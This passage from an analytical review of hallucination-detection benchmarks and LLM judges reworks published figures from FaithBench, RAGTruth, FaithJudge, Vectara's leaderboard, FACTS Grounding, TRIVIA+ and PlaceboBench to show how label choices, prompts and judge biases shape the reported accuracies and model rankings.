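| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| TrueTeacher | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |

The four general models average 80% on AggreFact, 83% on RAGTruth and 79% on TofuEval, but only 61% on FaithBench, so scores do not fall steadily as the generators get newer. FaithBench is the only corpus whose builders chose passages for their difficulty. GPT-4o helped choose those passages, but o3-mini-high did not, and it scored almost the same.

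The drop is in recall. Tamber and colleagues' published scores and label counts imply that GPT-4o caught 29% of FaithBench's hallucinated summaries and accepted 97% of the faithful ones. Its scores on RAGTruth's summaries imply a recall above 80% if at least a fifth of those summaries are labelled hallucinated.

By contrast, the six smaller fine-tuned detectors that Tamber and colleagues tested, excluding Bespoke-MiniCheck, average 76% on AggreFact but only 59% on RAGTruth and 60% on TofuEval, neither of which contains passages chosen for difficulty. HHEM-2.1-Open scores 12 points lower on RAGTruth than on AggreFact, although its developers had used RAGTruth's training data. These detectors may be worse at catching the errors of large language models, or may struggle with longer summaries, since many of AggreFact's are a single sentence. Checking each claim separately raises the six detectors'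 average to 65% on RAGTruth but lowers it to 58% on TofuEval. Unsuitable cut-offs could also lower their scores.

The prompt also affects the size of the drop. With a prompt from Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, o3-mini-high scored 82.1%, 79.8%, 69.2% and 68.8% on the four corpora. Its main drop came between RAGTruth and TofuEval, which are the same age, and it scored about the same on TofuEval and FaithBench. The TofuEval figure may be unreliable, because three combinations of model and prompt have exactly the same two scores there (69.2% balanced accuracy and 70.6% macro-averaged F1), which suggests either a small test set or a copying error.

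Using only TofuEval's council meetings probably also makes FaithBench stand out more. On TofuEval's main-topic interview summaries, GPT-4 scored 63.7%, close to GPT-4o's score on FaithBench, although those summaries came from 2023 models and nobody had selected them for detector disagreement. The source material and the kind of error can therefore lead to a low score even when the summaries are unfiltered and come from older models.

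The labels are also not equally complete, because RAGTruth's first annotators missed many errors and FaithBench's annotators had a tool to help find them. This could explain some of the difference between the two columns, though missed errors lower some judges' measured scores and raise others'.

### Two scores for GPT-4o on FaithBench

GPT-4o scored 56.2% on FaithBench in Bao and colleagues' paper and 62.5% in Tamber and colleagues' later comparison, although both started from the same 750 summaries. One reason is that Bao and colleagues scored every summary and let a single annotator's label decide, while Tamber and colleagues required a majority and left out the questionable and benign summaries.

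| Summaries | Most severe label from any annotator | Most severe label from a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 424 | 396 |
| Questionable | 77 | 67 |
| Benign | 74 | 84 |
| Consistent | 175 | 203 |

The later test therefore has 396 hallucinated summaries and 203 faithful ones, and leaves out 151 that a judge would be more likely to get wrong.

This explains only part of the rise, because GPT-4o also gave different verdicts. It flagged 89 of 750 summaries in the earlier paper, while the published scores in the later one imply that it flagged about 120 of 599. Even if all 89 earlier flags had fallen on the 396 unwanted summaries, which is unrealistic, its balanced accuracy under the new labels would have been only 61.2%. HHEM-2.1-Open and TrueTeacher, which need no prompt, each gained about half a point between the two papers.

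The prompt is the most likely cause of GPT-4o's extra flags. Both papers credit it to Luo, Xie and Ananiadou, but Bao and colleagues say their version asks for no reasoning, while Tamber and colleagues say theirs asks for step-by-step reasoning. The results differ even more between the two FACTS Grounding prompts. GPT-4o flagged 28 of 750 summaries with the earlier version and about 155 of 599 with the later one, which asks for a structured reply. Bao and colleagues suggested that reasoning misleads the judges, but the later results make the wording of their prompt a more likely explanation.

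### A judge that sees other summaries of the article

FaithJudge is a way of prompting a general model and involves no fine-tuning. It works as follows:

1. People label the doubtful spans in several models' summaries of an article, as FaithBench's annotators did.
2. The judge receives the article, those summaries and all their labels.
3. It also receives a new summary of the same article, without labels, and decides whether it is consistent with the article.

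Tamber and colleagues tested this on FaithBench by treating each of a passage's ten summaries in turn as the new one and giving the judge the other nine as labelled examples. One passage is about Rage Against the Machine and the German band Rage. If a labelled summary confuses the two bands, the judge has a strong hint to check the new summary for the same mistake.

The examples helped every model except the smallest Llama:

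| Balanced accuracy on FaithBench (%) | Best result without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini-high | 68.8 | 84.0 |

(The middle column takes the best of three prompts for each model, including one that checks the summary claim by claim.)

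A majority vote among several of these judges reached 80.7% at best, so Tamber and colleagues chose o3-mini-high alone as the standard version. Its verdicts on all 750 summaries were:

| Human label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 | 67 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 | 84 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 | 203 |

The 84.0% uses only the top and bottom rows. Scoring the same verdicts under other rules shows how much depends on the labels in between:

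| Counted as hallucinated | Counted as faithful | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | Consistent | 81% | 87% | 84.0% |
| Unwanted and questionable | Benign and consistent | 78% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Unwanted, questionable and benign | Consistent | 72% | 87% | 79.4% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the published counts. For the strictest rule, Tamber and colleagues report 77.6% on the subset of FaithBench that their leaderboard uses.)

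The choice of rule changes the score by up to 6 points, even with the same verdicts. The middle row is closest to Bao and colleagues' rule, though it still uses majority labels. In that row, FaithJudge is about 16 points ahead of RAGAS, the best detector in their paper, so the more lenient scoring explains only a small part of its lead.

FaithJudge cannot reliably identify benign additions. When Tamber and colleagues used it to label summaries as consistent, benign or unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries correctly and marked 51 as consistent. They therefore use it only for yes-or-no verdicts.

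### More examples, more flags

As Tamber and colleagues added examples, the judge's recall rose considerably and its specificity fell slightly. They show this only in a chart, but their other results allow an estimate of the total change. With the FACTS Grounding prompt and no examples, o3-mini-high caught about 44% of the unwanted summaries and passed about 94% of the consistent ones. With nine examples and FaithJudge's own prompt, it caught 81% and passed 87%. (The chart also has a point for ten examples, but those include the labels for the very summary under test.)

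Even with nine examples, FaithJudge misses nearly one in five unwanted summaries. Tamber and colleagues found that it underestimates hallucinations most clearly for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, which were among the worst generators in FaithBench. Hallucination rates based on its verdicts will therefore tend to be too low for such models.

The examples could raise recall by pointing to a specific detail in the article that summaries tend to get wrong, or by showing how strictly the annotators applied their rules. They may also simply make the judge more likely to call any summary hallucinated, because most of the examples on FaithBench are labelled that way. Testing the judge with labelled summaries of other articles would help separate these effects, since those examples could show the annotators' standards but not which details of the article being judged are easy to get wrong. Tamber and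 colleagues do not report such a test.

RAGTruth provides some indirect evidence. Tamber and colleagues took up to 150 sources from each of its three tasks, dropped any source where no response had a hallucination label, and gave o3-mini-high the other generators' labelled responses as examples.

| Balanced accuracy of o3-mini-high (%) | FACTS Grounding prompt | FaithJudge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
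| RAGTruth, question answering | 81.6 | 85.4 | 3.8 |
| RAGTruth, summarization | 80.3 | 84.9 | 4.6 |
| RAGTruth, data-to-text | 75.1 | 85.1 | 10.0 |
| FaithBench, all summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 | 12.4 |

Some of FaithBench's passages can mislead several models, so labelled examples should be unusually helpful there. For RAGTruth's ordinary news stories, the gain is less than half as large. The large gain in data-to-text writing may come more from labelling rules, such as the one that counts "no outdoor seating" as a hallucination when that field is empty. A judge could hardly guess that rule, but one labelled example would make it clear.

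Like fine-tuning on RAGTruth, the labelled examples may also teach a judge to ignore errors that the annotators usually missed, which would raise its measured accuracy. With Yu and colleagues' corrected labels, one could check how much of the gain on RAGTruth comes from this.

### Articles without labels and later models

FaithJudge needs labels on the same article, which limits where it is useful. A company whose assistant answers questions from thousands of changing documents cannot have people label several answers for each document. The method suits a fixed set of articles that every new model has to summarise, because one round of labels can be reused for years.

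It then matters whether labelled examples from 2023 and 2024 models help the judge catch errors by later models. In their conference poster, Tamber and colleagues show FaithJudge flagging a summary by Grok-3, a 2025 model, of a news story about an explosion at a chemical plant in China. The summary calls the chemical paraxylene carcinogenic, where the story has "reportedly carcinogenic", and says there were no casualties or leaks after an earlier explosion, where the story says there were "no reports" of any. The judge caught both dropped qualifications, which closely resemble the missing condition in the Harwick example.

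It also flagged the statement that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen", because the plant had only been planned for that city. This objection is weaker, since the story itself describes a government decision to "relocate the factory". The poster has no human labels for the Grok-3 summary, so the case illustrates how FaithJudge works but doesn't measure its accuracy on newer models. All the accuracy figures come from FaithBench's ten generators and RAGTruth's six, and the labelled examples in each test came from models of roughly the same period as the summary being judged.

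Some of the benefit should last. A later model could make the same mistake when summarising the passage about the two bands, and the annotators' view of a dropped "reportedly" doesn't depend on which model dropped it. But a better model will make fewer of the known mistakes, and the examples may not include anything like the errors it still makes.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose examples help only when one contains the same error as the new summary, and the judge then always catches it. Its recall for all other errors stays at the 44% it had without examples. To reach the observed 81%, two-thirds of FaithBench's hallucinated summaries would have to share an error with an example. If a later model shared only a third of its errors with the examples, recall would be about 63%, and if it shared none, 44%. If the examples mainly teach the annotators' standards instead,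 recall could stay close to 81%. To find out, people would have to label a later model's summaries of the same 75 passages without seeing FaithJudge's verdicts.

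## Leaderboards: how the judges that score current models were validated

Public leaderboards report hallucination rates for models whose answers nobody has checked by hand. The rates come from automatic detectors, which their developers usually tested on labelled answers from other, often older, models.

### Vectara's detector and its new articles

Vectara has run its leaderboard since 2023 with its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). This small trained model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and scores below 0.5 count as hallucinated. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models and used version HHEM-2.1-Open.

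Vectara keeps most details of HHEM's training confidential, but the training data included RAGTruth's training set, so HHEM learned partly from the errors of 2023 models and from incomplete labels. When Tamber and colleagues had HHEM check each claim separately, its balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose from 53% to 67%, but the leaderboard scores each summary as a whole.

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles, the prompt and the detector because the best models' scores had bunched together. The new collection has over 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. Some run to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and about half are complex texts, such as a chip's reference manual. Under the new prompt, models must not infer anything and must keep summaries under a fifth of the original's length. The detector is now the commercial version of HHEM. DEV.CO, describing the leaderboard as of May 2026,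 identifies this version as HHEM-2.3.

Hallucination rates rose sharply on Vectara's new articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10%. Vectara attributes the rise to harder articles, and the rates do increase with article length and complexity. But a detector may also produce more false positives on long technical text, and Vectara's announcement includes no human check of HHEM's labels on the new articles.

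The rates could also be too low. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the commercial detector's recall was 27% on RAGTruth++ and 61% on RAGTruth-Enhance. If the detector never raised a false alarm, Flash-Lite's 3.3% would mean a true rate of about 12% at 27% recall and about 5% at 61% recall.

### Rankings compared with human labels

A leaderboard's users may care more about which model is better than about the exact rates. Tamber and colleagues therefore ranked FaithBench's ten generators by how many of their summaries people had labelled as unwanted, questionable or benign hallucinations. They then counted inversions, which are pairs of models in opposite order in two rankings. Ten models make 45 pairs, so a random order would have 22.5 inversions on average.

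| Ranking | Inversions against the human ranking | Chance that a random order does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's HHEM leaderboard | 16 | about 1 in 7 |
| FaithJudge | 6 | about 1 in 900 |

(The right-hand column is calculated and does not appear in the paper.)

The HHEM ranking is thus only slightly better than chance by this test, but the test puts it at a disadvantage. The ranking presumably reflects all of the leaderboard's roughly 1,000 articles, while the human labels cover 75 that the builders chose partly because HHEM and other detectors disagreed about them. A model could do well on ordinary articles and badly on those 75. FaithJudge also had the advantage of labelled examples from the same passages.

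Six inversions may be about as few as one can expect, because even human labels rank the models differently depending on which summaries are counted. In the rates Bao and colleagues published, seven pairs of models swap places when benign and questionable summaries are counted along with unwanted ones.

### When a weak judge can still rank models

If h is the true share of a model's summaries that are hallucinated, the share that a judge flags is

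flagged share = recall × h + (1 − specificity) × (1 − h)

which is the same as

flagged share = (1 − specificity) + (recall + specificity − 1) × h

If the judge's recall and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 100%, the share of summaries it flags rises with h. Given enough summaries, the judge then ranks the models correctly, even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong. The ranking can be wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. In this invented example, the judge normally has 50% recall and 95% specificity.

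| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination rate | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Flagged, with the same error rates for both models | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| Flagged, if recall on A's errors is only 25% | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| Flagged, if specificity on B's faithful summaries is only 92% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

With equal error rates, the judge correctly ranks B as the better model, though the gap shrinks from 4 points to less than 2. Chance could sometimes reverse a gap that small on 1,000 articles, but almost never on 7,700. In the last two rows, the order is wrong because the judge's error rates differ between the two models, so adding articles only makes the wrong order look more certain.

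Recall would differ in this way if A were a newer model with subtler errors. But when hallucinations are rare, false alarms change the flagged share much more than missed hallucinations do. For a model with a true rate of 6%, one point less specificity adds 0.94 points to the flagged share, while one point less recall subtracts only 0.06. Most of the ten-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite could therefore come from false alarms if, for example, HHEM often flags Gemini 3 Pro's accurate rewording as hallucination. Checking this would require human labels on both models' summaries.

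Rankings can survive large differences between judges. Tamber and colleagues ran FaithJudge with three different models as the judge, and each judged the same three generators on 511 responses apiece:

| Responses flagged | Judge: o3-mini-high | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini-high | 64 | 29 | 94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

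The judges' estimates of o3-mini-high's hallucination rate differ by a factor of three, but all of them rank Llama 4 Maverick last. Their rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, which are two responses apart when Gemini is the judge.

Averaging has a similar effect outside hallucination research. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's ratings with an expert's on 180 outputs from nine models. The correlation was 0.67 for single outputs and 0.86 for the model ranking. Both figures are probably too high, because the expert could see the judge's scores while rating.

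Averaging scores doesn't remove a judge's bias towards particular models. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a judge rated outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference could be chance (p = 0.07), but a real bias of that size would matter on any leaderboard where the models' scores are close.

### FACTS Grounding's judges

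*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's benchmark of 1,719 human-written requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged whether the answers were faithful. A model's score was the average share of answers that the three judges passed, after answers that failed to address the request were removed.

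They tried seven prompts for each judge on 402 human-labelled answers and kept the one with the highest macro-averaged F1. Selecting prompts this way slightly inflates the published results. Even so, with their best prompts, the judges passed 32% to 56% of the answers that people had labelled as unfaithful.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) later kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and gave them a slightly different prompt. They tested the old and new judges on another 320 human-labelled answers.

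| | Recall, 402 answers | Specificity, 402 answers | Balanced accuracy, 402 answers | Recall, 320 answers | Specificity, 320 answers | Balanced accuracy, 320 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% | 83% | 75% | 29% | 88% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 95% | 69% | 15% | 99% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 89% | 72% | 28% | 79% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | – | 49% | 83% | 66% |
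| GPT-5 | – | – | – | 68% | 73% | 70% |

(These figures are calculated from the published rates, with hallucinated answers as the positive class. Claude may have had a different prompt in the later test.)

The original judges lost between 12 and 18 points of balanced accuracy from one set to the other, nearly all of it in recall. Subtler errors would produce this pattern, but so could more thorough annotators or a deliberate choice of difficult answers. Neither paper names the models that wrote the labelled answers. The later set contains only 68 unfaithful answers, so each recall figure could be off by around 10 points.

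The new judges are better but still weak. A judge that passed all 320 answers would have a plain accuracy of 79%, higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash at 76% and GPT-5 at 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the old prompt scored within half a point of both on macro-averaged F1, so the choice of judges was also close.

If the judges had the same error rates as they did on the 320 answers, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%, because the judges would wrongly flag the rest of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the grounding table with 74.2%. Much of the gap between that score and 100% may therefore be false alarms, although Cheng and colleagues say that the wider set of benchmarks, which includes this one, leaves considerable headroom.

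By the same calculation, a model that hallucinated in every answer would score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Answers that fail to address the request also lower a model's score, but only by 1 to 5 points in the original benchmark. Unless they lowered these two models' scores far more, the judges must flag the models' answers more readily than those in the validation set, and one pair of error rates cannot describe how the judges behave on every model.

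### Averaging several judges

Jacovi and colleagues used three judges because models tend to favour their own answers, by 3.23% on average in their tests. All three judges ranked OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview lowest on both the public and the private half of the requests, but they agreed less about the best models. On the public half, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked itself first, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

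The judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and models from Google and OpenAI hold the top four places for grounding. Bias towards models from the judges' own developers could contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because several OpenAI models rank near the bottom.

Averaging is a compromise between biases, and the result need not be right. *Humains-Junior* (2025) presents a small model and compares it with GPT-4o on 500 questions, using three judges:

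| Answers judged accurate | GPT-4o | Humains-Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as judge | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT as judge | 69.0% | 77.6% |
| Gemini as judge | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| Average | 73.5% | 72.7% |

The paper treats the near tie as evidence that opposite biases cancel out. The biases do cancel in the average, but Claude might be right and the other two judges wrong, or the reverse. Without human labels on these answers, the average shows only the judges' combined opinion.

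### OpenAI's grader

AI labs also use judges, which they often call graders, to report hallucination rates for their own new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader that extracts factual claims from ChatGPT answers and checks them on the web. The grader checks whether claims are true rather than whether a supplied source supports them. By this measure, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's.

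People independently assessed the claims that the grader had extracted, and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people had. The relabelling of RAGTruth had a similar result. OpenAI does not give the number of claims, or say whether the inspectors knew which verdict came from the grader. If so, they may have been more inclined to accept the grader's objections, especially where it cited a web page.

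Agreement of 75% is close to how often people agree with each other on similar work. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled 200 claims as true or false and agreed on 73% of them. GPT-5 nano agreed with each student on about 77%.

But a grader can agree with people on most claims and still be poor at identifying the false ones. Suppose the grader marks 20 of 100 claims as false and people mark 15, with only 5 in common. They agree on 75 claims, but people disagree with the grader on 15 of the 20 it marked as false, and kappa is only 0.14. OpenAI does not report how many claims the grader and the people each marked as false.

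The design also doesn't measure whether the grader overlooks claims when it breaks up an answer. Nobody checks the overlooked claims, so they cannot lower the agreement rate.

The 75% figure applies to the grader and conversations from 2025. In its system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI covers hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Users flag the errors they notice, so these cases probably contain a larger share of obvious errors than ordinary answers do. For safety evaluations more generally, OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that graders and datasets change, so readers should not usually compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards. A changed grader also needs to be checked against human judgments again.

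### The age of the labels and of the models

| Judge | Source of the human-labelled text | Models scored |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Models of about 2020 to 2024 | More than 130 models, up to 2025 |
| Commercial HHEM, new articles | RAGTruth's 2023 models, in Yu and colleagues' tests | Models of late 2025, with updates to May 2026 |
| FaithJudge | Models of 2023 and 2024 | 30 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 from 2025 |
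| FACTS Grounding, original judges | Unnamed models, no later than January 2025 | Models of 2024, such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| FACTS Grounding, new judges | Unnamed models, no later than December 2025 | Models up to late 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 grader | Unnamed models, no later than August 2025 | GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o |

The newest models scored by HHEM and FaithJudge came out one to three years after the models that generated the labelled text. For FACTS Grounding and OpenAI's grader, the gap could be a few months or more than a year. Google DeepMind and OpenAI could clarify the gap by naming the models that generated their labelled text, and could test for generator shift by reporting the judge's recall and specificity separately for each model.

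## TRIVIA+ and PlaceboBench: newer human-labelled test sets

Two test sets from 2026 have human labels on answers that were not selected because detectors disagreed about them. Chen and colleagues, from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, presented TRIVIA+ in July 2026. Blue Guardrails built PlaceboBench from questions about medicines. Only PlaceboBench contains answers from 2026 models. More than two-thirds of the answers in TRIVIA+ come from open models released between December 2023 and February 2024, so its models are about as old as FaithBench's.

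### Seven requirements for a benchmark

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a hallucination benchmark should have:

- natural errors, not ones that someone inserted or requested
- test labels that people have verified
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes, since developers often have to train detectors on imperfect labels
- both contradictions of the source and unsupported additions
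- answers from several generators
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks in their comparison meets all seven requirements. That result depends on the requirement for flawed training labels, which only TRIVIA+ fully meets, because RAGTruth meets the other six. The list also sets no limit on the age of the generators. Chen and colleagues write that a benchmark is only as relevant as the models it uses, but they accept that this is a moving target. RAGTruth's six models from 2023 are enough to meet their requirement for generators.

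### Where the answers in TRIVIA+ come from

TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers to questions from five existing datasets, each with a source text. The team first put the questions to a commercial model. They cannot name it for legal reasons, but describe it as a 2024 release with more than 150 billion parameters. They kept the questions where the model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. Two open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, then answered the same questions.

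| | Answers | Hallucinated | Share of all hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 1,006 | 18.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-7B | 532 | 41.2% | 20% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1,686 | 42.6% | 64% |

A detector's recall on TRIVIA+ is therefore mostly its recall on Mixtral's errors.

The filter probably affected the kinds of error in the corpus, even though it did not use any detector's verdict. The published detection rates fit a test set with 197 hallucinated answers that contradict the source and 27 that only add to it. In RAGTruth, additions were much more common than contradictions. An answer that shares no words with the correct one is often simply wrong. DROP, the largest of the five datasets, also requires counting and arithmetic on a paragraph. Half the answers to its questions are hallucinated, and these make up 60% of the hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+.

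Chen and colleagues argue that the filter did not favour errors that are easy to detect, because detectors did about equally well on answers with almost no word overlap and on those with slightly more. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on the questions the team left out.

### Up to six annotators for one answer

A pool of eighteen annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no claim about the question and count as faithful. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, followed by another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then removed the least accurate annotators, and three people labelled each of the remaining answers.

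The labelling was difficult. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Where three people labelled independently, Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two labellers, was 0.46. If three people are each right 77% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 87% of the time. The final labels may be better than that because the weakest annotators had left, but a 10% error rate would not be surprising.

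### A plain judge against trained detectors

The plain judge is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. A second version adds three examples that the judge got wrong. The team also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each corpus's labels and ran SelfCheckGPT, which here compares an answer with three others generated by Claude.

| | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
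|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RAGTruth, question answering** | | | | |
| Plain judge | 86 | 79 | 82 | 62 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 70 | 91 | 81 | 67 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 92 | 27 | 59 | 35 |
| **TRIVIA+** | | | | |
| Plain judge | 82 | 71 | 77 | 69 |
| Judge with three examples | 85 | 68 | 76 | 69 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 77 | 70 | 74 | 66 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 73 | 77 | 75 | 68 |

(The specificities, and the balanced accuracies of SelfCheckGPT and Mistral, are calculated from the published figures.)

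The plain judge's F1 is 8 points higher on TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth, but its balanced accuracy is 6 points lower. They move in opposite directions because about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+.

The judge loses about 8 points of specificity but less than 4 of recall. Subtler errors would mainly have lowered recall. The additional false alarms could come from questions on which the judge miscounts, or from hallucinations the annotators missed.

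The judge matches the trained detector on TRIVIA+ even though the scoring favoured the other detectors. For SelfCheckGPT and the fine-tuned Mistral, the team picked the cut-off that gave the highest F1 on the test answers, which they acknowledge may inflate the results. When Niu and colleagues tested detectors on RAGTruth, their fine-tuned Llama scored 15 F1 points higher than GPT-4-turbo. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models and a more careful prompt have closed the gap.

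Fine-tuning works far better on errors written to order. Trained and tested on HaluEval's questions, the same Mistral model has an F1 of 99.6%.

### The effect of longer sources

The sources in TRIVIA+ average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. RAGTruth's question-answering sources average 1,300, and none exceeds 2,800. Chen and colleagues report that every detector does much worse on the long texts.

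| F1 by length of source (%) | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 71 | 72 | 62 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 73 | 70 | 50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 74 | 73 | 51 |
| *Share of answers hallucinated* | *40* | *37* | *28* |

A smaller share of the answers about long texts are hallucinated, as the bottom row shows, and this alone could explain the plain judge's 9-point drop in F1. A judge with 82% recall and 71% specificity at every length would have an F1 of 73% on the short texts and 64% on the long ones, which is also a 9-point drop. This calculation assumes that the test answers have the same hallucination rates as the whole corpus. If they do, there is little sign that long sources made the plain judge worse.

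The other two detectors lose 22 and 23 points, far more than the hallucination rate can explain. Mistral was trained on fewer long texts because the team had to drop the longest 16% of its training examples.

Some detectors can't handle the longest texts. ReDeEP looks for signs of hallucination in the internal calculations of a Llama 2 model as it processes an answer. For between 14% and 22% of the test answers in TRIVIA+, depending on the model's size, ReDeEP needed more memory than a 95-gigabyte graphics processor has.

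ReDeEP also provides a small test of generator shift. Chen and colleagues measured how often it scored a hallucinated RAGTruth answer higher than a faithful one, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Using Llama-2-13B, ReDeEP did so 80% of the time on that model's own answers but 73% on answers from all six generators. With Llama-2-7B, the difference was only 1 percentage point.

### Labels with deliberate mistakes

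TRIVIA+ comes with four alternative sets of labels that contain known mistakes. One consists of a judge's verdicts, about a quarter of which disagree with the human labels. The other three each change 15% of the human labels. The first of these adopts dissenting labels from a few annotators, the second adopts randomly chosen dissenting labels from any annotator, and the third flips labels regardless of what any annotator thought.

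| Accuracy measured with (%) | Plain judge | Judge with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 74.9 | 73.8 |
| Dissenting labels from a few annotators | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Dissenting labels chosen at random | 70.7 | 68.4 |
| Random flips | 66.4 | 65.6 |
| A judge's verdicts as labels | – | 93.0 |

Using one judge's verdicts as labels raises the measured accuracy of the other judge, which is given examples, by 19 points. The two judges make many of the same mistakes, and these labels count the shared mistakes as correct. A corpus labelled by a language model can therefore greatly overstate how well similar judges perform.

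Disputed human labels lower a judge's score much less than random flips do. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mostly about answers that are also hard for detectors. The judge is often already wrong on those answers, so changing a label makes some of its wrong verdicts count as right. Any mistakes left in the final labels are probably of this kind. If so, they lower the judge's score by only a few points, and most of its errors are real.

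Flawed labels also hurt training slightly, lowering the fine-tuned Mistral's F1 from 66.3% to between 63.1% and 64.3%. Random flips caused the largest drop, and the results section reports no significant difference between random and realistic mistakes, although the paper's introduction claims that realistic ones are worse for detectors.

### PlaceboBench and its publisher's product

PlaceboBench has 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres, paired with documents from the European Medicines Agency. Seven recent models answered each question, giving 483 answers. People marked the spans that the documents do not support and reviewed the marks. According to Blue Guardrails, the share of answers containing hallucinations ranged from 24% to 65% across the models and was about 45% overall. The news site AI-Radar reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February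 2026, had the highest rate of the models tested, which would make its rate 65%. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a lower rate.

Blue Guardrails then used these answers to compare seven detection tools, including the one it sells.

| | Accuracy on whole answers (%) | F1 on marked claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Guardrails | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 62.3 | – |
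| RAGAS with GPT-5.2 | 62.0 | – |
| Azure, Google Cloud and MiniCheck | between 53.6 and 62.3 | 22 to 24 |
| Vectara | 53.6 | – |
| Passing every answer | 55 | 0 |

(The bottom row is calculated.)

The company compares these accuracies with the 45% that a tool would get by flagging every answer. A tool that passed every answer would get 55%, which is a stronger baseline, and Vectara's detector scores below it.

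The cut-offs partly explain this. For tools that return a score, the company chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on the same 483 answers, which can reduce accuracy. A detector with uninformative scores would get its best F1 by flagging every answer, but its accuracy here would be 45%. If the company had chosen the cut-offs for accuracy instead, none of these tools would have finished below 55%, the accuracy of flagging nothing.

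Azure's result isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its tool can't accept sources longer than 55,000 characters, so Blue Guardrails tested it on only 294 of the answers.

The winning tool's F1 on claims is very high, given how often careful annotators disagree about spans. A tool that matches human labels this closely probably follows the same detailed rules as the annotators. That could help a customer who shares those rules, but the competing tools had no chance to learn them. Someone outside the company would have to label new answers and run all seven tools on them to find out how much of the lead remains.

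Other vendors' comparisons have different winners. The *AI Guardrails Index*, from Guardrails AI (a different company with a similar name), ranks Guardrails AI's own detector and its version of MiniCheck at the top.

For newer generators, the low score of RAGAS with GPT-5.2 matters more than the winner's high score, because Blue Guardrails did not build that judge. Since 45% of the answers are hallucinated, its accuracy of 62% implies a balanced accuracy between 58% and 65%. Bao and colleagues measured 62% for RAGAS with GPT-4o on FaithBench, whose passages they had chosen because detectors disagreed on them. PlaceboBench shows that a judge can score this low on current models even when passages are not chosen that way.

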